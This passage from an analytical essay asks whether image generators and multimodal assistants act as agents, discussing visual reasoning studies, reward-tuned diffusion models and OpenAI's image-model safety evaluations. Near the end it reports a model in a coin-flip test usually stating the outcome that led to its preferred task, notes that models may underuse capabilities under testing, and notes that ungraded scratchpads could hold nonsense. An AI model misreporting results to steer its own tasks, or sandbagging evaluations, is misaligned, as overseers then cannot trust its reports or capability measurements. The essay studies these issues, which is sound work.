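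| What the model had besides the question, the original photograph and its hint | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.2% |
| A second copy of the photograph | 58.6% |
| A generated picture based on the hint | 49.7% |

Compared with the hint alone, the generated picture made the answers worse overall, correcting eight errors but introducing 28 new ones. The generator often altered or lost the relevant detail. Where the hint called for a closer view, 72.1% of answers were correct with a crop of the real photograph and 51.2% with a generated picture, although this comparison covered only 43 questions.

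Adding a picture lowered accuracy by an average of 3.7 points across ten tasks and 13 pairings of a language model with an image generator. BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which draw their own pictures, each did worse on eight of the ten tasks. The main exception was judging whether an object would fit in a given place, where accuracy rose in 12 of the 13 pairings, by up to 23.8 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that a drawing of the object in place shows exactly the situation in question. When they let two Qwen models decide whether to use a picture, the models requested one on only 2% to 12% of questions, and their accuracy stayed close to that of text alone. This is compatible with the models having some sense of when drawing is worthwhile, though they may just tend to answer in text.

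Other interventions give conflicting results. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that changing the visual part of a model's reasoning had little effect on its answers, which depended mainly on the text. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports that a corrupted or missing picture did more damage than missing or contradictory text. The difference may come from the tasks, because the final output in *VBVR-Pro* is an image, and a model can hardly continue a picture without the previous one.

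*ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) found that forcing a unified model to draw while it reasoned was no better than reasoning in text on one benchmark and worse on another. It concludes that a model has to learn both how to make a useful picture and how to use it. A model can sometimes learn from pictures and later work without them. In *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026), removing three intermediate pictures from a counting task lowered accuracy from 64% to 56%, but removing seven raised it from 60% to 66%.

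Swapping pictures in this way shows whether a model uses a drawing, but not whether it chose the drawing for its usefulness. To test that, the experimenter would have to change which drawing is useful and see whether the model draws something else. For example, a model might be able to sketch the clean-up poster either as blocks of layout or as a detailed heron. The blocks are more useful if the next step is to check that the date fits, and the heron is more useful if the next step is to check that volunteers will recognise the bird. A model that switches sketches to suit the next step is using them as means to an end.

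### Gemini's interim images

Google sells a version of this process. According to its developer guide, *Nano Banana image generation*, the Gemini 3 image models make up to two interim images during their thinking stage "to test composition and logic". The last image from this stage is also the finished picture. Developers can't turn thinking off in the API, but they can view the interim images afterwards.

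For the clean-up poster, the model might draw the heron, detect that its wing covers the date and redraw the poster with the date higher up. Volunteers wouldn't see the first picture, which would serve only to improve the second. This would resemble how ToolArtist redraws its own pictures. But Google doesn't explain how the model evaluates an interim image, or how often it changes anything as a result. The guide also describes the purpose as refining the composition. Nothing in it suggests that the model assesses whether the poster will bring in volunteers.

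Developers could test whether the inspection has any effect by collecting interim images with a visible fault, such as a covered date, and counting how often the finished picture is free of it. They would need to compare that rate with the rate for first drafts, because a second attempt might avoid the fault by luck. If 70% of first drafts for this prompt have a readable date, but 95% of the pictures that follow a faulty draft do, the model is probably correcting the fault. If only about 70% of those later pictures do, it may just be drawing again.

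### An advertisement that responds to sales

An image becomes an action when an agent makes it in order to change something outside the conversation. Companies already offer most of what such an agent needs. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* reports that OpenAI names localised advertising as one of the system's uses. OpenAI also made image generation available inside Codex, its coding agent, so an agent building a campaign website can make the pictures for it as part of the same job. That account ends with the finished picture, and an agent that then receives the sales figures and redraws the advertisement is a hypothetical extension.

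Suppose such an agent publicises the river clean-up. It shows a poster of a heron to 2,000 people, and 10 sign up. It shows a poster of a heap of litter to another 2,000, and 30 sign up. It then drops the heron and draws a new poster with more litter. An experimenter could test whether the agent is responding to the sign-ups by swapping the two counts before the agent sees them. If the agent then drops the litter and draws more herons, the image depends on its expected effect, and the poster passes the test more clearly than any flowchart or sketch could.

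A much simpler system can look the same from outside. A program could show eight finished posters in rotation and keep whichever brings the most sign-ups. The poster on display would then depend on its effect, and swapping the figures would change which one was kept. But the image model drew all eight before there were any figures, and it would have drawn the same ones however volunteers responded. Any agency here belongs to the running system, and most of it to the few lines of code that count the sign-ups. The pictures made after the results come in are therefore the ones to examine. If those change in response to the figures, something involved in making the pictures is responding, and not just something that picks among them.

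### Deciding in text and drawing elsewhere

That something may still not be the image model. In OpenAI's API, a mainline model decides on a picture and a separate image model renders it. Write R for the results so far, T for the prompt and V for the picture. If the image model receives only the prompt, then

p(V | T, R) = p(V | T)

Once the prompt is fixed, the results make no further difference to the picture. It follows that

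I(R; V) ≤ I(R; T)

where I measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. The picture can't reveal more about the results than the prompt does. If the figures are equally likely to favour the heron or the litter, there is one bit to pass on. A prompt that always names the more successful subject carries the whole bit. A prompt that always reads "an inviting poster for a river clean-up" carries none, and then nothing in the picture can respond to the figures, however skilled the image model is. It will still choose a subject, but from its own habits.

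The inequality limits what information gets through, but does not by itself show where the choice is made. Suppose the agent writes, "The heron brought 10 people and the litter brought 30. Draw the next poster." This prompt passes on the results and leaves the image model to work out what to draw. An illustrator given the same brief would be making a decision, and an image model that drew litter, but switched to herons when the numbers were reversed, would be doing something similar. The experimenter can test this on the image model directly, without the agent. If the model can reason in text before drawing, as Gemini 3 Pro Image can, it may make the choice in that text, which raises the same question within a single product. A model like BAGEL, which mostly matched keywords to objects when it drew without reasoning first, would probably draw a heron and some litter whichever number was higher.

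The image model usually depends on another program for the figures. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image* page lists search as supported, so the model could look up what herons look like, but without function calling it could not query the organiser's sign-up system. The program that queries the system also decides how to describe the results, and can leave the image model with almost no choices to make.

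The agent can also influence the picture by rejecting versions it doesn't like. If it asks for eight posters and keeps one, its selection adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information that aren't in the prompt. The inequality applies to each poster before selection, but not to the one the agent keeps. An experimenter who read only the prompts would therefore underestimate how much the agent had shaped the poster, and one who saw only the published poster might credit the image model with choices the agent made by rejecting the other seven.

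## Whether a separate question about image generators remains

Premise 4 of the inheritance argument is that if an assistant's pictures carry its agency, no separate question remains about whether image generators are agents. A question about the generator is separate if its answer could change while the assistant stays the same. In OpenAI's API, a developer can keep one mainline model and switch between several image models. If one of those image models could be an agent while another was not, a full account of the mainline model would leave open whether the generator is an agent. In a shared-token model such as Emu3.5, the same network writes and draws, so a developer can switch only the decoder while keeping the assistant the same.

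### Three places for a goal and four ways to draw

Whether a picture is an agent's output depends on what has the goal and on how the developers connected the language model to the image generator. The table shows, for each combination, whether the picture comes from the thing that has the goal.

| Design | If the weights have the goal | If the persona has it | If the running system has it |
|---|---|---|---|
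| Shared tokens | Yes, for whatever the image tokens settle | Yes, if the model is still acting as the assistant while it draws | Yes |
| Shared attention | Fully or partly, depending on whether the image side has its own weights | Possibly, through internal vectors in every layer | Yes |
| Passed vectors | Only for what the vectors determine | Possibly, through a limited number of vectors | Yes |
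| Written prompt | Only for what the prompt determines | Only for the choices the assistant put into words | Yes |

If the goal is in the weights, the source of the picture depends on whether text and images share those weights. In a shared-token model they do, so the weights that encode the goal also generate the heron on the clean-up poster, just as they would generate a word. This assumes that assistant training changed those weights, which it did not in the version of Emu3 that generates images. The goal might also have little influence on drawing, much as models that had learned about Kaelorix's strawberries could rarely draw them.

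Among models with shared attention, the answer varies. Transfusion uses one set of weights for nearly everything, so the reasoning about shared-token models also applies to it. BAGEL has a separate set for the picture it is generating. If a company gave assistant training only to BAGEL's language weights, the poster would be the joint product of both sets. The language weights could steer the picture towards litter because that would help the volunteers, while the image weights still pushed it towards the herons they were trained to produce.

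When a language model passes vectors to a diffusion model, none of the weights that contain the goal are used to draw the image, and the diffusion model determines everything the vectors don't specify. A written prompt usually specifies even less. In FLUX.2, Mistral Small encodes the prompts, and if it had a goal, that goal could affect the poster without the assistant's involvement.

If the goal belongs to the persona, sharing weights matters less than whether the model stays in character while it draws. In a shared-token model, the image tokens continue the assistant's own turn, so the character may well continue into them. But GPT-4o's comics suggest that a request for a picture can bring out a different character. In BAGEL, the image side might receive the Assistant's choices through the language side's vectors, although the evidence for this route mostly concerns facts rather than goals.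 A system that passes vectors has less room for those choices because a fixed number of vectors must represent the whole conversation.

A persona's influence on an image is easiest to establish when the Assistant writes a prompt for it. The prompt is ordinary text, which made up most of the Assistant's training, and anyone with access to it can read what the Assistant chose. OpenAI's explanation for the lower rate of violations in thinking mode relies on the persona influencing images this way. However, that influence doesn't extend beyond the wording of the prompt.

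If the running system has the goal, the picture is an agent's output in all four designs. This holds even when a chat model gets the picture by a tool call, although the image generator itself need not be an agent. The designs differ only in how finely the system can control the picture.

This answer is a problem for the inheritance argument. A system that recruits volunteers could search a photo library instead of generating pictures, choose a photo of a heron, and switch to one of litter when the sign-up figures changed. The library photo would serve the goal as much as a generated picture does. An assistant's pictures would still be an agent's output, but that conclusion would not depend on premises 1 and 3.

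### The case that the question is moot

A supporter of premise 4 can accept all this and reply that it no longer matters in practice, because most people probably now use image generation through an assistant. The user describes a need, and the assistant decides whether to draw, what to look up and how to word the prompt. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, the model in ChatGPT Images 2.0 is "no longer a standalone product" but a capability within OpenAI's platform. In Codex, it is available in the same workspace as code, slides and browser automation.

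The best argument for this view is that finding out whether the image model has agency would change little, because anyone who wants to predict what the pictures will do in the world has to study the whole system either way. If researchers proved that the image model has no agency, the assistant could still publicise the clean-up with misleading pictures and keep the ones that worked, because it has the tools, the notes and the sign-up figures. If they proved that the image model does have a goal, it could pursue that goal only through the picture, without seeing the results, and the assistant could reject the picture.

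This is persuasive where the assistant makes the choices, but often the user does. The prompt for OpenAI's whiteboard picture dictated the notes word for word, which left an assistant little to decide. The argument also assumes the assistant will notice when the image model adds something unwanted. If training on graders' preferences had taught the image model to make every riverbank sunny, an assistant with similar tastes would accept the pictures, and studying the assistant's goals would not reveal why the riverbanks were always sunny. A constant slant like this is a habit, not agency under the working definition, but it could still affect a very large number of pictures.

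The published figures do not show how many images involve an assistant, because they combine ChatGPT with the API. OpenAI counted more than 3 billion images a week in September 2026, and Mediasat reports 4 billion a week in November. If one in twenty of the November images came from a program that called an image model directly, that would be 200 million a week.

### Image models without an assistant

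Companies still offer image models separately from assistants. OpenAI sells developers access to GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026), and other models, such as FLUX.1-dev, can be downloaded. A program can send a prompt to either kind of model without involving a conversational model, in which case no assistant's choices could explain the picture.

Developers also train these models with rewards, so the models do more than imitate their training images. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced one such training method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that most people who use a diffusion model want something such as an attractive picture, and do not care how closely the model matches its training data.

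Black and colleagues tried rewards for file size, beauty and fit with the prompt. At a fixed 512 by 512 pixels, the size of a JPEG file depends only on how well the picture compresses, and they rewarded small files in one task and large files in another. For beauty, they used a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. For fit with the prompt, a vision-language model described the picture, and a program scored the description's similarity to the prompt.

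The two file-size tasks have opposite rewards, so training for large files should produce the opposite habit from training for small ones. The training process therefore adapts to what it is rewarded for, as Kenton and colleagues' account of agents requires. The finished generator probably does not adapt in this way. Black and colleagues chose file size partly because captions rarely mention it, which makes it impossible to control through a prompt. If a user told a generator tuned for small files that the printer now needed large ones, it would very likely keep drawing pictures that compress well, like the thermostat that keeps switching on the cooler in a cold room.

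Researchers in this field often call the generator an agent. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) describes an agent that moves from a noisy picture to a cleaner one through "denoising actions". The whole run can also be described as a single decision, as with UniGRPO. Black and colleagues set out both descriptions and prefer the one with many decisions, because the exact probability of each small step can be calculated, while the probability of a whole picture cannot feasibly be calculated. The word "action" therefore reflects a choice that makes the training work and is not evidence that the generator plans.

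Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought the comparison of pictures within a group to flow-matching models. Simple rules supplied two of their rewards. When a prompt specified a number of objects, the reward was

r = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

so a picture with three herons instead of four scored 0.75. When a prompt asked for a sign with certain words on it, the reward was

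r = max(1 − edits needed / characters requested, 0)

A sign that read "CLEAM-UP" instead of "CLEAN-UP" needs one edit in eight characters, so it scores 0.875. A third task used PickScore, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer.

This training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95%, higher than GPT-4o's, and its accuracy at rendering text from 59% to 92%. A generator with no assistant behind it can therefore become very good at following such instructions. When the researchers trained on preferences without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the pictures lost much of their variety. Such a generator is easier to predict, but only because its pictures vary less, as with the assistant that always draws a heron.

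Bu and colleagues explain that DanceGRPO, also from 2025, adds randomness to the denoising path in the same way. It optimises a reward model's score for the finished output. In their survey of the field, Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers that followed Flow-GRPO, covering pictures, video, speech and 3D models.

The work continued through 2026. Bu and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev and found that training on the easiest prompts made the model much worse, the hardest prompts were barely better than a random selection, and prompts of medium difficulty worked best. Their training program therefore keeps a running average of the model's rewards and picks prompts close to that level. The program, rather than the image generator, does this adapting as circumstances change.

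*Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still treats each denoising step as an action, but for generators that need only a few steps. As the number of steps falls towards one, the description of image generation as a series of decisions becomes a description of it as a single decision.

A developer could give one of these generators a better claim to agency. DDPO accepts any score for the finished picture, so the score could be the number of people who sign up after seeing a poster. The training prompts could include facts about the audience that change which poster works, such as "these residents ignored the last heron". A generator that learned to use those facts might draw litter instead of a heron when a new prompt gave it a reason to. If it did, it would pass the test that the file-size generator probably fails, without an assistant's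 involvement. The generator would have to work out what a prompt implies, which the models in Niu and colleagues' tests could rarely do without writing first.

### A decoder with its own reward

The same issue can arise inside a native system. Emu3.5's optional decoder is a diffusion model, and so is the final stage of BLIP3o-NEXT. A developer could apply DDPO or Flow-GRPO to either diffusion model alone, using the language model's image tokens or vectors in place of the prompt. That reinforcement learning would be separate from the assistant's.

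Suppose an assistant has learned that a bleak poster attracts the most volunteers, and it samples tokens for a grey riverbank covered in litter. A decoder trained on graders' preferences might render those tokens with warm light and clear water, because graders liked such pictures better. The litter would still be there, but the poster would no longer look bleak. The assistant could correct this only by inspecting the result and drawing again.

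An experimenter could measure the decoder's effect by saving one set of tokens, rendering it with the decoder before and after its reward training, and showing each poster to a different group of potential volunteers. Any difference in sign-ups would come from the decoder. The effect would probably be small where the tokens determine most of the image, and larger in BLIP3o-NEXT, where the diffusion stage does more. Even a large effect would not make the decoder an agent, since it might add warm light to every image, whatever its purpose. Finding out whether it does would require studying the decoder itself, because this can't be determined from the assistant's training.

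### How OpenAI assesses its image models

OpenAI's practice has moved away from premise 4. In 2025, it relied on its existing evaluation of GPT-4o and ran no further tests of dangerous capabilities on the image output. In 2026, it assessed its image models separately under the three categories of its Preparedness Framework.

| Category | ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) | ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) |
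|---|---|---|
| AI self-improvement | OpenAI set it aside because image models can't create and execute code in the relevant way | OpenAI set it aside for the same reason |
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI set it aside for the same reason | Both image models fell below the High threshold in adapted language-model tests |
| Biology and chemistry | An expert found a few pictures accurate enough to help a novice, and OpenAI applied the safeguards for a High-capability model | Both image models fell below the High threshold in biology, and OpenAI kept the safeguards as a precaution |

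For the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI wrote prompts for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins. It then asked a bioweapons expert to check them. This test measures what a reader could do with a picture, so it concerns depicted plans, like the flowchart of a bank robbery.

In the Images 2.5 tests, the model drew both a scratchpad of its reasoning and an answer, but OpenAI graded only the answer. A model could therefore fill the scratchpad with nonsense and still get full marks. OpenAI does not name the tests or give scores, so outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold the models were.

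By contrast, OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the High threshold in cybersecurity. If the image models were copies of a language model at that level, one might expect them to do about as well. The difference is only weak evidence against premise 1 for these products, because drawing an answer may be much harder than writing it, and an assessment of a language model can include tasks that require it to run code.

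OpenAI's reason for setting self-improvement aside applies to the image model alone, not to the system that uses it. An image model can draw a page of working code, and another program can read that code and run it. Such a program is readily available in Codex. This is unlikely to add much danger, because an agent that can already write code gains little from receiving it as a picture.

The tests in the 2.5 card measure what the model knows and can put into an image, not what goals it has. A model with expert knowledge of biology and no goals would score well, and a model with a harmful goal would score badly if it knew little. A low score also doesn't prove that a model lacks knowledge, since it may not use all of its capabilities, as Everitt and colleagues found with assistants. The tests are still useful for safety, because a model that can't answer the questions could do little harm in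 that area, whatever its goals.

The test in the 2.5 card that comes closest to measuring disposition uses prompts that OpenAI wrote to elicit forbidden pictures. With Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to an acceptable picture, OpenAI's safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that the safeguards missed. The share of acceptable pictures ranged from 10.4% for sexual content to 90.4% for political content. These figures don't show whether the image model itself tends to avoid harm, because they also reflect the checks around it, some of which run before it draws anything.

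An experimenter could test a stand-alone image model for goals by having it answer in a picture, an idea borrowed from OpenAI. In the coin-flip experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually completed the text with the result that led to the task it preferred. The experimenter could tell the image model that heads means its next job is a cheerful poster and tails means a gory one, then ask it to draw the coin as it landed. Since pictures of coins may show heads more often, the experimenter would repeat the test with the jobs swapped. A model that draws heads 70% of the time in both versions has a habit of drawing heads, but if the figure falls to 40% when heads leads to the gory poster, the picture depends on which job the model was told would follow.

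A model might also draw heads equally often in both versions because it can't tell which side of the coin leads to which job. The experimenter should therefore first ask it to draw whichever side leads to the cheerful poster. Only a model that gets this right in both versions has shown that it could act on a preference if it had one.
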